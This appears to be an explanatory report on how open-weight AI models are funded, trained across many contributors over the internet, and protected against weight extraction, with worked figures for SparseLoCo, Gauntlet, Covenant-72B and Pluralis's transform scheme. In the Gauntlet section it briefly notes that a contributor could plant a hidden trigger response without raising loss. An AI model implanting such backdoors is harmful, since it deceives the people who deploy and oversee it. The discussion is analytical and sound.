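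Other companies are making similar moves. Abridge is building a medical model on Nvidia's open weights, and Decagon, which makes customer-service software, sends 80% of queries to its own models. Companies also have reasons besides cost to do this. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French open-weight developer Mistral, tells business customers that closed models give suppliers too much power, and points out that Anthropic cut off the coding company Windsurf while building a competing product. Mistral can use this argument to sell its services even to customers who could download its models for free.

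Savings for a typical user are harder to estimate. If closed models cost six times as much, as in the research that Eastwood described, a customer who switched to an open model would save about 83%, provided it did the work equally well with the same number of tokens. But Lambert thinks open models will almost always cost more for customers who simply want a finished product, because large closed providers spread the cost of hosting and development over many users. Both can be right, because tokens are only part of the cost of an AI system. Harvey buys enough tokens, and employs enough specialists, for cheaper tokens to matter more than the other costs.

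Many developers have evidently decided that switching is worthwhile. Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, reports figures from Vercel, whose software passes developers' requests to many models. Open-weight models handled 7% of its token traffic in December 2025 and 56% in August 2026. Their share of spending must be much smaller, at about 18% in August if the six-to-one price ratio holds.

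Companies that connect users with open models have also become valuable. In August the payments company Stripe paid $7.5 billion for OpenRouter, which gives developers access to hundreds of models through one interface. In September Nvidia paid nearly $13 billion for Hugging Face. Each price was more than Moonshot raised in its July round, and neither OpenRouter nor Hugging Face had to pay for training the models that made its service useful.

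Some of this value comes from unpaid work. In *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, Lee, Li and Widder (2026) classified 7,681 accepted changes to llama.cpp, a free program for running models on personal computers. The share contributed by individual volunteers fell from about 65% in the project's early quarters to about 30% by 2026, as companies and the core team did more of the work. Roughly 800 of the changes were for supporting Nvidia's chips, nearly twice as many as for Apple's.

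Lee and colleagues argue that chip makers and model websites gain control of this software while volunteers and model developers do much of the work of making models run on it. The number of changes shows where the effort went but is little evidence of who profited. Ownership is clearer, because the program's founding team joined Hugging Face in February 2026 and Nvidia bought Hugging Face, the main developers' employer, in September.

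Prime Intellect, which became known for decentralized training, has moved towards the same part of the market. In *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference*, Palazzolo describes it as a "neocloud", one of many companies that help app developers run open models. Investors valued it at $1 billion in July, and it is buying another start-up to make its service faster.

Prime Intellect's move toward hosting makes sense because a host earns money from each request. But Palazzolo describes the hosting market as very crowded, so a profit isn't guaranteed. The company hasn't left training entirely. Lambert mentions its Lab, a partly closed tool that other companies can use to train models.

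### Companies that make their money elsewhere

Nvidia has the largest reported budget for open models, at $26 billion according to reports cited by Interconnects. Interconnects attributes the spending to Nvidia's interest in having many customers for its chips. If only two or three companies can build good models, those companies can bargain hard over chip prices or design their own chips. Nvidia therefore publishes most of what others need to train a model.

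If each extra dollar of chip sales brought Nvidia 50 cents of profit (an invented figure), the programme would have to generate $52 billion in sales that wouldn't have happened otherwise to recover $26 billion. These sales would be hard to measure because demand for Nvidia's chips has other causes. Interconnects predicts that open developers will depend more and more on Nvidia's money, and that the strategy will have a few years to show a return. Its writer helped to build Ai2's Olmo models and favours open development, but still thinks open models will most likely end up doing specialised and routine work while closed ones keep the most valuable markets.

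Alibaba and Amazon sell cloud computing, so an open model can bring them customers even if the model itself earns nothing. Jamison and Yu found a clear immediate return from openness only for Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba has nevertheless kept the weights of its latest flagship, Qwen4-Max, private. This would fit Habibi's prediction that a company closes its model when it is well ahead of the open alternatives, but one decision could have many other causes.

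Amazon has instead released its own open model, Ergo. It already hosts other companies' models, but a deal with Moonshot would mean giving Moonshot part of the revenue from Kimi. With Ergo, Amazon can offer customers an open model and keep all the hosting income. Ergo came out only on 1 December, so nobody can yet tell whether that income will pay for a successor.

Such support can end quickly, as it did at Meta. The company's advertising business paid for its Llama models, which were once the standard choice for people who wanted open weights. In July 2025, *If open source is to win, it must go public* warned that Meta could stop releasing models or add restrictions to its licence at any time. Meta has since replaced Llama with Muse, a model family it introduced as a closed product.

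Despite the change, Interconnects notes that many companies still run systems built on Llama 3, because released weights keep working after the developer loses interest. But those users have to look elsewhere for a better model. Meta could still reverse its policy. Interconnects argues that opening Muse Spark 1.2, a strong model in the new family, would badly hurt revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI, which depend on selling tokens much more than Meta does.

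OpenAI's release of the gpt-oss weights in August 2025 was a smaller commitment, because the company kept its stronger models private and continued to sell access to them. A company report carried by WIXX put OpenAI's annualised revenue at more than $20 billion in 2025, about 250 times what MiniMax earned that year. OpenAI can easily afford to give away a weaker model, but it has little reason to give away its best one, because sales of that model pay for everything else.

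### Public and non-profit money

Public institutions have paid for open models since before the current AI boom. France's national research centre supported BLOOM. Sweden produced GPT-SW3 because ChatGPT was poor at Swedish and other Nordic languages. Two federal technology institutes and the national supercomputing centre developed Switzerland's Apertus. In the United States, the non-profit Ai2 develops the Olmo models.

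These projects can release everything because they don't need to sell access, but they reach far fewer users than commercial models do. *If open source is to win, it must go public* compares monthly downloads from Hugging Face in May 2025. Llama 3.1-8B had about 6 million, roughly 200 times as many as the 29,000 for Ai2's OLMo 2-7B. Pythia, an older model from the non-profit EleutherAI, had 900,000, so non-profit models can attract users. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, because one person may download a model many times and a hosting company may download it once to serve thousands of customers.

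The paper argues that public funding has gone to the wrong stage. Governments and research bodies sometimes pay for training, but rarely for the computers and staff that let people use the finished model. It proposes "public AI", in which public money would pay for hosting, fine-tuning and collecting user feedback as well as the first training run. Universities, national laboratories or public utilities would run the service, and private companies would make commitments on openness and safety.

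One objection is that commercial hosts already offer open models cheaply. The paper replies that these services depend on terms a company can withdraw. Meta's later change of direction illustrated this risk. The risk is a good reason to protect access, but a government could do that more cheaply by paying for backup hosting than by building a complete public service.

Another objection is that public technology projects tend to be slow and wasteful and that private interests may take them over. In response, the paper cites successes such as GPS and CERN, the European physics laboratory. These show that public bodies can run demanding technical projects, but neither had to replace its main product every few months to keep up with private competitors. The paper doesn't estimate what its plan would cost. Three of its four authors belong to Public AI Network or AI Sweden, organisations with an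 interest in this kind of funding.

According to the paper, government funding for hosting open models would also lower costs for Meta and other companies that build products on them. A public service would therefore need rules about who may use it for free, or taxpayers could end up subsidizing commercial products.

### Which money has reached the frontier

Investors or large technology companies have been the main funders of every open model so far that came within about six months of the best closed ones. Investors, with some help from customers, have paid for Kimi, whose last two flagships were two to three months behind when their weights were released. Large technology companies paid for Llama 3.1 405B, which was about as close in 2024, and for Ergo, which was nearly six months behind. The technology companies have been less consistent, since Meta changed course and Alibaba now keeps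 its flagship private.

Nvidia may join them, given its budget, but its most open models have not come close to the leading models on broad tests. Public and non-profit funding has paid for smaller models that are more useful for research and neglected languages than for competing with the leaders. The open models OpenAI has funded from its spare income are also weaker than the ones it sells.

Near-frontier open models therefore depend mostly on investors who expect today's losses to turn into profits. If API revenue keeps growing as it did in the summer of 2026, companies such as Zhipu could eventually pay for their own research. If growth slows, they will need more outside money or revenue-sharing deals, or they will have to stop giving some models away. Lambert suggests that a consortium could instead pay for one shared model, which may become the only way open developers can afford to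 keep competing at the frontier.

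## Training a model with many contributors and paying them

A group can train a large model by pooling its members' computers instead of their money. In standard training, however, each machine holds a copy of the model and exchanges a full update with the others after every step, which takes far too long over home internet connections.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long standard training would take over home internet connections for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. At 60 megabits a second, a typical home upload speed, each exchange would take about 8 days, and the roughly 235,000 exchanges needed would take about 5,000 years. Each exchange could finish within ten minutes only if the model had no more than about 600 million weights.

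### Sending less, less often

DiLoCo, a method from 2023, lets each machine train its own copy of the model for many steps before it sends its pseudo-gradient, the net change in its weights. In tests, exchanging these only once every 500 steps cut traffic 500-fold with only a small loss of quality. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, and the loss of quality grows with the number of machines. According to Epoch AI, going from one machine to eight does as much harm as cutting the computing power by a third. If that pattern continued to 10,000 machines, they would need about six times as much computing as a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

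Machines can also send smaller messages. Sparsification means sending only some of the numbers in the pseudo-gradient, usually the largest. Quantization means rounding the numbers so that each takes fewer bits. Both methods lose information, so machines often save whatever they didn't send and add it to the next round's change, a technique called error feedback.

SparseLoCo combines all of these techniques. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, set out its four steps, here partly in words:

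change = old weights − weights after *H* local steps

message = *Q*(Top-*k*(*β* × leftover + change))

new leftover = *β* × leftover + change − message

new weights = old weights − *α* × average of all messages

Top-*k* divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and keeps the *k* largest entries in each block. *Q* rounds each kept entry to one of four levels, which takes 2 bits. *β* shrinks old leftovers slightly each round, and *α* sets how far the shared model moves. With one machine, no compression and *α* at 1, the new weights would be that machine's weights.

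Suppose that one weight changes by 3 units every round, that *β* is 0.95, and that the machine includes only totals above 8 in its message. The total is 3 after the first round, 5.85 after the second (0.95 × 3 + 3) and 8.56 after the third, when the machine sends it. Small but consistent changes are therefore still sent, but with a delay.

Covenant AI, a company that trains models over the internet, used SparseLoCo for its largest model with *k* set to 64 and reported more than 146-fold compression. A block of 4,096 numbers at 32 bits each takes 131,072 bits. SparseLoCo sends only 64 numbers from the block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. That comes to 896 bits, about 146 times less. Compared with 16-bit numbers, the compression would be 73-fold. The machines sent messages only once every 30 steps, so they sent about 4,400 times less data than if they had exchanged full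 32-bit updates after every step.

Sarfi and colleagues compared methods by training a model with 512 million weights on eight workers. Each total in the table is the size of a message multiplied by the number of exchanges. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Method | Exchanges | Size of one message | Total per worker | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 2,445 | 1.02 GB | 2,494 GB | 2.69 |
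| DiLoCo | 163 | 512 MB | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo (compressed messages after every step) | 2,445 | 10 MB | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo, sending 3.12% of entries | 163 | 17 MB | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, sending 0.78% of entries | 163 | 5.5 MB | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

SparseLoCo probably beat DiLoCo, despite sending so much less, because its leftovers also serve as momentum. DiLoCo's momentum is a running total of past changes, and each update continues partly in their direction. Without momentum, DiLoCo's loss rose from 2.760 to 2.868. SparseLoCo's leftovers are also a running total of past changes, so it can do without separate momentum. To test this, Sarfi and colleagues had each DiLoCo worker keep its own running total and repeatedly delete the largest entries, as SparseLoCo does. The loss was 2.761, almost the same as with normal momentum. However, their largest test model had only 2 billion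 weights, and two of the four authors work for Covenant AI.

### One round of Gauntlet

Contributors who earn money for training have a reason to cheat. They might send random numbers, copy someone else's update, or register several times and send the same update under each name. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, a system that tries to pay contributors according to how much their updates improve the model.

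Gauntlet runs on Bittensor, a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together) with its own currency, TAO. Bittensor is divided into "subnets", each devoted to one kind of AI work, where miners do the work and validators score it. The network pays both in newly created tokens. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), an empirical study of the network, put its market value at about $2.12 billion, the highest of any decentralized AI project at the time.

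At the start of a round, every contributor, or "peer", has the same model and receives its own portion of the training text. The peer trains on that text, and optionally on more, then uploads its compressed pseudo-gradient to cloud storage that it controls. The validator can read this storage and ignores uploads that arrive outside a short time window.

The validator first runs checks that take little compute on many of the peers. It looks for missing or badly formatted updates and compares a few of each peer's weights with its own to see whether the peer has fallen behind. A peer that fails loses a quarter of one part of its score, so repeated failures soon push it out.

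The main test takes longer, so the validator applies it to only a few randomly chosen peers, five per round in the first run. It measures the current model's loss on a sample of text, moves the model a small step in the direction of the peer's update, and measures again:

loss score = loss before − loss after

If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.498, the peer scores 0.002. A harmful update gets a negative score.

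To catch copying, the validator runs the same test on the text it assigned to that peer. Honest training should improve the model more on the assigned text than on random text. The validator counts +1 toward the peer's running average when it does and -1 when it doesn't. A copied update fits the text of the peer who made it, so it has no advantage on the copier's text, and the copier's average stays near zero. A peer might still pass by copying most of an update and training briefly on its own text, because the validator records only which improvement is larger.

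Loss scores vary a lot from round to round, even for a peer that does the same thing every time. The order of the peers within a round is more reliable. The validator therefore ranks the peers it has just tested and updates their ratings with OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. The peer's final score is this rating multiplied by the running average from the copying check. Payment then depends on the square of the score:

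share of payment = (score − lowest score)² ÷ the sum of these squares for all peers

Squaring scores favours one strong peer over many weak ones. Suppose someone has ten chips and scores rise in proportion to computing power. They get 10² = 100 units if they register all the chips as one peer, but only 10 units in total if they register each chip as a separate peer. This makes it less profitable to register many times, but it also puts people with little hardware at a disadvantage.

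Finally, the validator chooses the highest-scoring peers. Every peer downloads the chosen peers' updates and merges them with equal weight, so all the peers reach the same new model.

Lidin and colleagues tested Gauntlet by training a model with 1.2 billion weights over 20,000 rounds. The model scored within half a point of a conventionally trained comparison model on three benchmarks. They couldn't measure how much text the peers used, but estimated it at between 100 and 200 billion tokens, versus 120 billion for the comparison model. The peers may therefore have needed more data for the same result. The model learned faster than the comparison model in the first half of the run, which suggests that the payments encouraged peers to do extra work.

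Gauntlet measures only the immediate effect on loss, so a contributor could probably train in a hidden response to a rare phrase without raising the average loss. It also depends on a few central parties. All updates pass through a cloud provider, and in the first version the validator with the most tokens at stake supplied the official copy of the model and the list of peers whose updates to merge.

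### Checking the work itself

A network could instead check whether a contributor did the calculation. Ideally, each update would come with a short mathematical proof, but Long found no effective way to produce such proofs at the scale of leading models. Even two machines that both do the calculation correctly can get slightly different results from the same data because of rounding.

The alternative that Long describes is a deposit, or stake, combined with spot checks. A contributor puts up money before taking part, and validators occasionally repeat a calculation, allowing for small rounding differences. If the result is wrong, the contributor loses the stake. For cheating to lose money on average, the stake must satisfy

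stake > saving from cheating ÷ chance of a check

If faking a step saves a contributor $10 and validators check 5% of steps, the stake must exceed $200, or faking every step will be profitable on average. If checks catch only half of the faked steps they examine, the minimum stake doubles to $400.

Delays also require a larger stake. A cheater who can fake 20 steps before the first result comes back saves $200 and has a 64% chance of facing at least one check, so the stake must exceed about $312. Checking 5% of steps adds roughly 5% to the computing bill, and honest contributors have to lock up money as well as supply chips. These measures don't deter someone who is willing to lose money to damage the model.

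### What Covenant-72B achieved

Covenant AI went on to use SparseLoCo and Gauntlet to train a much larger model, which it released in March 2026. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe it as the largest collaborative training run over the internet so far. The model has 72.7 billion weights and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes 6 operations per weight per token:

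6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

That is about a twelfth of Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5.

Accounts of the run give different numbers of participants because they count different things. On average, 24.4 peers submitted an update in each round and the network merged 16.9 of them, with a maximum of 20. At least 70 different IDs contributed over the whole run. The report treats 70 as a minimum number of participants because an ID can change hands, but one person can also register several IDs, so the true number could be lower. Unchained's *Covenant AI Calls Bittensor Decentralization Theatre, Exits Network as TAO Falls 15%* nevertheless describes "more than 70 independent contributors on commodity hardware". The hardware wasn't ordinary either, since Covenant AI expected each peer to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are expensive data-centre chips.

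The peers trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their chips were busy about 94.5% of the time. The figure was 82% for INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-weight model that Prime Intellect had earlier trained over the internet. Lidin and colleagues say that each peer's connection was limited to 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads, but at those speeds the exchange would have taken much longer than 70 seconds. A compressed update for this model is about 2 gigabytes, so uploading one would take about 145 seconds and downloading 20 would take over ten minutes. The real connections must have been roughly ten times faster, unless the limits applied to each chip separately. The run shows that compression works at this scale, but it doesn't show that a home connection is enough.

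The comparison models in the table were trained in ordinary data centres. K2, from the LLM360 project, is a different model from Moonshot's Kimi K2. All scores are percentages.

| | Covenant-72B | LLaMA-2-70B | K2 (65B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 2 trillion | 1.4 trillion |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 56.8 | 57.4 | 53.8 |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 80.9 | 79.6 | 76.0 |
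| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.6 | 82.6 | 82.5 |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 44.0 | 49.4 | 48.0 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 80.6 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| WinoGrande (pronoun puzzles) | 75.9 | 80.4 | 76.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.1 | 65.6 | 65.5 |
| Average | 69.6 | 71.3 | 69.3 |

Covenant-72B roughly matches K2 and scores slightly below LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on almost twice as much text. Covenant-72B took the lead on MMLU only after a short final phase of training on selected text, including instructions and maths. Before that phase it scored 62.5, below both other models.

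These comparison models were old by the time Covenant-72B came out. Meta released LLaMA-2 in July 2023 and LLM360 released K2 in 2024, and open models had improved a great deal since then. The results show that strangers with rented or owned data-centre machines can train a large model about as well as one organisation could two or three years earlier, but they don't show that such a network can compete with current models.

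### How far the networks could grow

Long expects networks that pay contributors to assemble far more computing power than any company, and cites Bitcoin as an example. Bitcoin miners used about 17 gigawatts of electricity on average in 2022. The 350,000 H100 chips that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would use 0.24 gigawatts, about a seventieth of that.

This comparison is already out of date. Large technology companies are now building individual sites that use about a gigawatt, which reduces Bitcoin's advantage to about 17 times. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of AI chips was equivalent to 15.7 million H100s. At Long's figure for power per chip, these would use about 11 gigawatts, in the same range as all Bitcoin mining in 2022.

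Comparing electricity use also overstates Bitcoin's size relative to AI, because AI chips cost much more per watt than mining equipment. Epoch AI values Bitcoin's mining equipment at about $30 billion, which would pay for roughly one gigawatt-scale AI site. Such a site could train a model using about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, enough for a leading model in 2025. Mining equipment can't train models, so the comparison shows only how much investment a token can attract.

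Epoch AI found that by December 2025, the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing power behind leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. The computing power used in these runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up around the middle of 2031. Epoch AI considers this technically possible but doubts that the networks can gather enough chips this decade.

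Covenant-72B doesn't change that picture much. It falls within the range of the largest earlier runs in Epoch AI's analysis, which used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations. To stay on the twentyfold trend, a network would need to complete a run of about 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2026, around twenty times the size of Covenant-72B. If the leading companies' runs have kept growing fivefold a year, they are now about 5,000 times the size of Covenant-72B.

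Epoch AI probably also overestimated the speed of Covenant AI's network. It estimated 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, about 300 times slower than a leading data centre. According to the Covenant-72B report, each peer processed about 11.8 million tokens every 21 minutes. With 17 peers, this comes to about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, more than 4,000 times slower than the data centre.

The networks still have room to grow. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. At that rate, a network could complete about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, similar to the number used to train GPT-4. Folding@home reached its peak without paying anyone, although its volunteers could take part with an ordinary home computer.

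### Who pays when the weights are free

Covenant AI released Covenant-72B under a licence that lets anyone use it for free, so the peers' income didn't depend on customers paying for the model. Peers earned tokens during training, and a peer who wants to use them to pay for chips and electricity has to sell them first. In effect, token buyers pay for the training, along with existing holders, whose share of the supply shrinks as the network creates more tokens.

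This can raise enough money for a run of this size. The run took 6,190 rounds of about 21 minutes each, or roughly three months of continuous training. An average of 24.4 peers used eight chips each, for a total of about 426,000 chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $4 per chip-hour, the computing would have cost about $1.7 million. By April 2026, the token of Covenant AI's training subnet had a market value of more than $150 million, according to The Defiant's *TAO Tanks 20% as Major Subnet Developer Accuses Bittensor Founder*. A small fraction of that would have covered the computing cost, although market value is not the same as cash.

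It is less clear why anyone should want the token in the long run. Bitcoin's buyers want bitcoins, so mining needs no other product. A training token could gain value if people had to spend it to use the model, but nobody needs tokens to run weights they have downloaded. Without such a use, the token's price depends mainly on what buyers expect others to pay later. The reveal of Covenant-72B helped to set off a 90% rise in TAO, the token that paid for the model, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya praised Bittensor's approach on a podcast.

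Long proposes giving contributors ownership shares in a model whose full weights nobody can extract, so that users have to pay. Income would then come from customers instead of token buyers, but the model would no longer be open.

### The break with Bittensor

Covenant AI left Bittensor on 9 April 2026, the month after it released its model. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling a network that was supposed to have no owner. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) explains that three people jointly approve changes to Bittensor. Dare said that Steeves controlled this group in practice, had stopped new tokens from going to Covenant AI's subnets, and had sold tokens to put pressure on the company. According to Unchained, stopping the tokens would have ended the team's income.

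Steeves denied this the next day. The Defiant reports that Steeves admitted selling some of the subnets' tokens, but said that the subnets weren't running and that the sales were less than 1% of Steeves's investment. Steeves also denied being able to stop payments alone. A member of the Bittensor community accused Dare of selling a large number of tokens while leaving. When these reports came out, nobody had independently verified that accusation, and the dispute was unresolved.

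The price of TAO fell from about $338 to a low of $253, or 25%. The training subnet's token lost almost 63% in a day. Contributors paid in these tokens earned much less for the same work, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their updates. A contributor who has bought chips in the expectation of token income bears this risk as well as the usual risk that the model turns out badly.

Whoever is right about Steeves, the technical design already gave some parties much more power than others. A peer could join without permission, but in the first Gauntlet run the validator with the most tokens decided whose updates counted. Steeves co-wrote the Gauntlet paper. Payments could therefore depend on a few people even though anyone was free to do the work.

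### A contest between whole models

Bittensor's training subnet kept running after Covenant AI left. It ran a contest under the name Teutonic from 2 June to 10 August 2026, which produced Teutonic-I, a model with 8.6 billion weights. Steeves is the first author of the report on it. The contest used a simpler method than SparseLoCo. Each miner downloaded the current best model, the "king", improved it privately in any way they liked, and submitted the whole model as a challenger.

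According to *Teutonic-I 10B*, dendriteholdings' download page for the model, the validator tested the king and the challenger on the same passages of text. The challenger won only if its average loss was lower than the king's by more than 0.0015, with a statistical margin that allowed roughly a 0.1% chance of error. At that rate, chance alone should have produced at most about two false winners in 2,163 duels. Challengers won 203, so most of the improvements on this test were probably real.

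The contest doesn't require miners to send updates every few minutes, but it wastes much more work. More than 90% of the challengers lost, and the shared model gained nothing from their training. By comparison, the network in the Covenant-72B run merged about 69% of the updates it received. Each miner in the contest also has to train a complete model alone, which limits how large the model can be.

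An earlier Bittensor contest had similar problems. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) explains that Subnet 9 paid only the winner, which encouraged miners to hoard their models. The paper proposes splitting one model between many machines so that miners would have to cooperate. In Teutonic, each winner's model became the starting point for everyone else, but a miner might still hold back an improvement until it was large enough to win.

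On eleven benchmarks, Teutonic-I averaged 62.3%, compared with 57.6% for Covenant-72B, which has over eight times as many weights. The difference may be due more to the training data than to the contest. Miners chose their own training text, and dendriteholdings doesn't identify the datasets used in the contest's tests or say whether anyone checked them for benchmark questions. Nobody had independently reproduced the scores. The files on the download page don't include the tokenizer, which converts text into numbers the model can read, so users can't run the model from those files alone. The page recorded 181 downloads in a month.

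### Payment in kind

The day before Covenant AI left Bittensor, the AI Alliance (2026), a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched a project that rewards its contributors without tokens. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) invites governments, universities and companies to train a shared open model. In return they get the improved model, the right to build their own versions of it, credit for their contributions and a say in how the project is run. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, is its chief science adviser.

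In AI Alliance's Project Tapestry, members train the model by federated learning, so sensitive data stays with them, and a central team reviews and merges their changes. *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*, from a planning meeting in Paris in May 2026, describes a system that could also remove one member's changes later. The members know one another, so they have less need for Gauntlet's tests against anonymous cheaters. According to the technical website of *Project Tapestry*, the project plans to start with an existing open-weight model and build its own once it has enough data and computing power.

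Tapestry's first trials finished in September 2026 and involved BharatGen in India and Monash University in Australia, with more machines in Sydney and Virginia. Training continued when a site lost its connection. But when the sites merged their models half as often, with the same total amount of training, the result was about a third worse, a much larger drop than DiLoCo's developers reported. Differences in data could explain this. DiLoCo and SparseLoCo usually give every machine a similar mix of text, while Tapestry's members have data in different languages and on different subjects, which may make their copies of the model differ more.

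Differences in hardware caused trouble too. The Indian site had more computing power, so it finished training on its data first and merged only a couple of updates from its Australian partner. Another trial trained a model on local text to adapt it to a particular culture. This changed the model's answers to surveys about values but didn't significantly change its behaviour in open-ended conversations. Members who join to get a model that reflects their culture may therefore need more than a share in the training.

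Payment in kind suits an organisation with data that the shared model lacks. A government that contributes text in a neglected language gets a model that works better in that language, even if everyone else can download it too. An organisation that contributes only chips has less reason to join. If the base model is open, outsiders can download it and build their own versions without contributing, so the main extra benefit for the chip owner is influence over the project.

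At the Paris meeting, the organisers listed computing power and funding among the main obstacles. Tapestry planned to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026. It won't attempt a frontier-scale model before the summer of 2027, and only if it has secured enough computing power, data and money.

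## Charging for a model that many parties hold

Organisations that can contribute only chips would have more reason to join a shared network if customers paid to use the model and contributors received a share of the revenue. But charging requires excludability, the ability to keep out people who haven't paid, which is hard to achieve when many separate parties handle the weights.

Two research projects aim to make it possible to charge for a model that many parties hold. In Protocol Learning, each contributor holds one part of the model, and the network is designed to stop anyone from assembling the whole. In OML, short for "open-access, monetizable and loyal", companies can host the whole model on their own machines, and the owner uses hidden test questions to catch companies that don't pay.

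### Access rights as pay

Pluralis Research, the company developing Protocol Learning, wants to compensate contributors with the right to use the finished model. As Long describes the plan, the network would issue credentials in proportion to the computing power each contributor supplied, and the model would answer only requests that came with a credential. A contributor who supplied 2% of the computing power would get 2% of the credentials, and could use them or sell them to customers. Participants would also run the model together after training, each computing part of every answer.

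The credentials would be worth little if someone could take the whole model. A thief could run it in a single data centre, which costs less than passing every request between machines over the internet, and then charge less than the network. Petals, an earlier volunteer network that passed requests between machines, produced at most about 6 tokens a second with a 70-billion-weight model. Contributors who expected to be undercut would have no reason to join. Long therefore requires that nobody can extract a working copy with less computing than training the model from scratch would take.

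Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, use a softer standard, the excludability ratio:

excludability ratio = computing needed to make an equally good copy ÷ computing used to train the original

If the original model cost $100 million to train, a ratio of 0.6 means that a copy costs $60 million, including whatever the attacker spends on taking part in the network. At a ratio of 1, stealing the model saves nothing, and near 0 the copy is almost free.

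Long and colleagues think a ratio above 0.1 would very likely still put a copy out of attackers' reach. That may be true of individuals, but the most likely thief is a company that wants to sell the model. At a ratio of 0.1, a $100 million model would cost $10 million, which would be a bargain for a well-funded company like Moonshot.

### Making stolen pieces incompatible

A language model passes text through a series of layers. Pluralis divides the layers into consecutive blocks, called stages, and gives each participant only one stage. The participant receives numbers from the previous stage, runs them through its own layers and passes on the result. Several participants hold copies, or replicas, of each stage, so the work can continue when one of them leaves.

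Splitting the model isn't enough to protect it, because an attacker could leave and rejoin under new names until it had collected every stage. Unextractable Protocol Models (UPMs) therefore keep changing the weights, so that stages collected at different times don't fit together. At each boundary between two stages, the process works like this:

1. The participant before the boundary generates a random invertible transform, which is a multiplication that another multiplication can exactly undo.
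2. It applies the transform to the last weights in its stage and sends the transform to its neighbour.
3. The neighbour applies the reverse transform to the first weights in its own stage.
4. Both participants delete the transform.
5. After a set time, such as 30 seconds, they repeat the process with a new random transform.

If *V* stands for the last weights of one stage, *U* for the first weights of the next and *T* for the transform, the two changes cancel:

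(*V* × *T*) × (*T*⁻¹ × *U*) = *V* × *U*

The whole model therefore gives the same answers as before. The table shows an invented model with two stages, each of which only multiplies its input by one number.

| Step | Transform | Stage 1 multiplies by | Stage 2 multiplies by | Whole model multiplies by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 1 | 4 | 12 | 1.25 | 15 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6 | 2.5 | 15 |
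| 3 | 10 | 60 | 0.25 | 15 |

An attacker who copies stage 1 at step 1 and stage 2 at step 3 has a model that multiplies by 3 (12 × 0.25) instead of 15. To repair it, the attacker needs the combined transform from steps 2 and 3, which is 0.5 × 10 = 5. The attacker received the step 3 transform while holding stage 2, but never saw the one from step 2. Trial and error would soon find a single missing number, but in a real model each transform is a large grid of numbers, with about 4.2 million entries for Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model.

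Pieces from two consecutive steps are easier to match, because the attacker knows the only transform that separates them. The network therefore makes newcomers wait two steps before starting work, so nobody can leave one stage and immediately join the next.

Long and colleagues prefer orthogonal transforms, which rotate or reflect the numbers without stretching them. This keeps rounding errors small. The errors still build up over thousands of steps in the low-precision formats common for inference, so each participant keeps a more precise copy of its stage on disk, transforms that copy and reloads the working version from it.

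### The odds of collecting every stage

Most language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its input to its output. This links the weights at the two ends of a stage, so an attacker can't simply match the stages one pair at a time. It has to get all of them within three consecutive steps, since it can then convert the earliest and latest pieces to fit the middle step. Long and colleagues estimate the chance of this as

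chance of extraction ≈ (*T* − 2) × (3*pR*)^*S*

Here *T* is the number of transform steps, *p* is the share of the network's machines that the attacker controls, *R* is the number of replicas of each stage, and *S* is the number of stages.

Suppose an attacker controls 1% of the machines in a network with 4 replicas and 8 stages. Then 3*pR* is 0.12, and the chance of extraction per step is about 0.12⁸, or 4.3 × 10⁻⁸. Over 10,000 steps, the chance is about 0.04%. Over 90 days with a step every 30 seconds, or 259,200 steps, it is about 1%. The formula overestimates the risk, and a fuller version gives about 0.03% and 0.7%. Without transforms, the attacker could combine stages from different times and would have an 87% chance of collecting them all after 100 steps, or 50 minutes.

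The protection weakens quickly as the attacker's share of the machines grows. By the fuller version of the formula, an attacker with 2% of the machines would have about a 70% chance of success over the same 90 days. More replicas also weaken the protection, because they give the attacker more positions it could occupy. Pluralis's largest public run so far had 7 stages, with about 15 machines on each of the middle ones. If outsiders could join every stage of such a network, an attacker with 1% of the machines would almost certainly succeed within 10,000 steps.

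These figures assume that the network reassigns machines to stages at random at every step. Long and colleagues suggest letting each machine keep its stage, which should make an attack much harder. But the figures also assume that participants delete the transforms. A dishonest participant could stay in one stage, save every transform it receives and use them to align pieces from different times at that boundary. The formula doesn't account for this. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme's security depends on most participants being honest.

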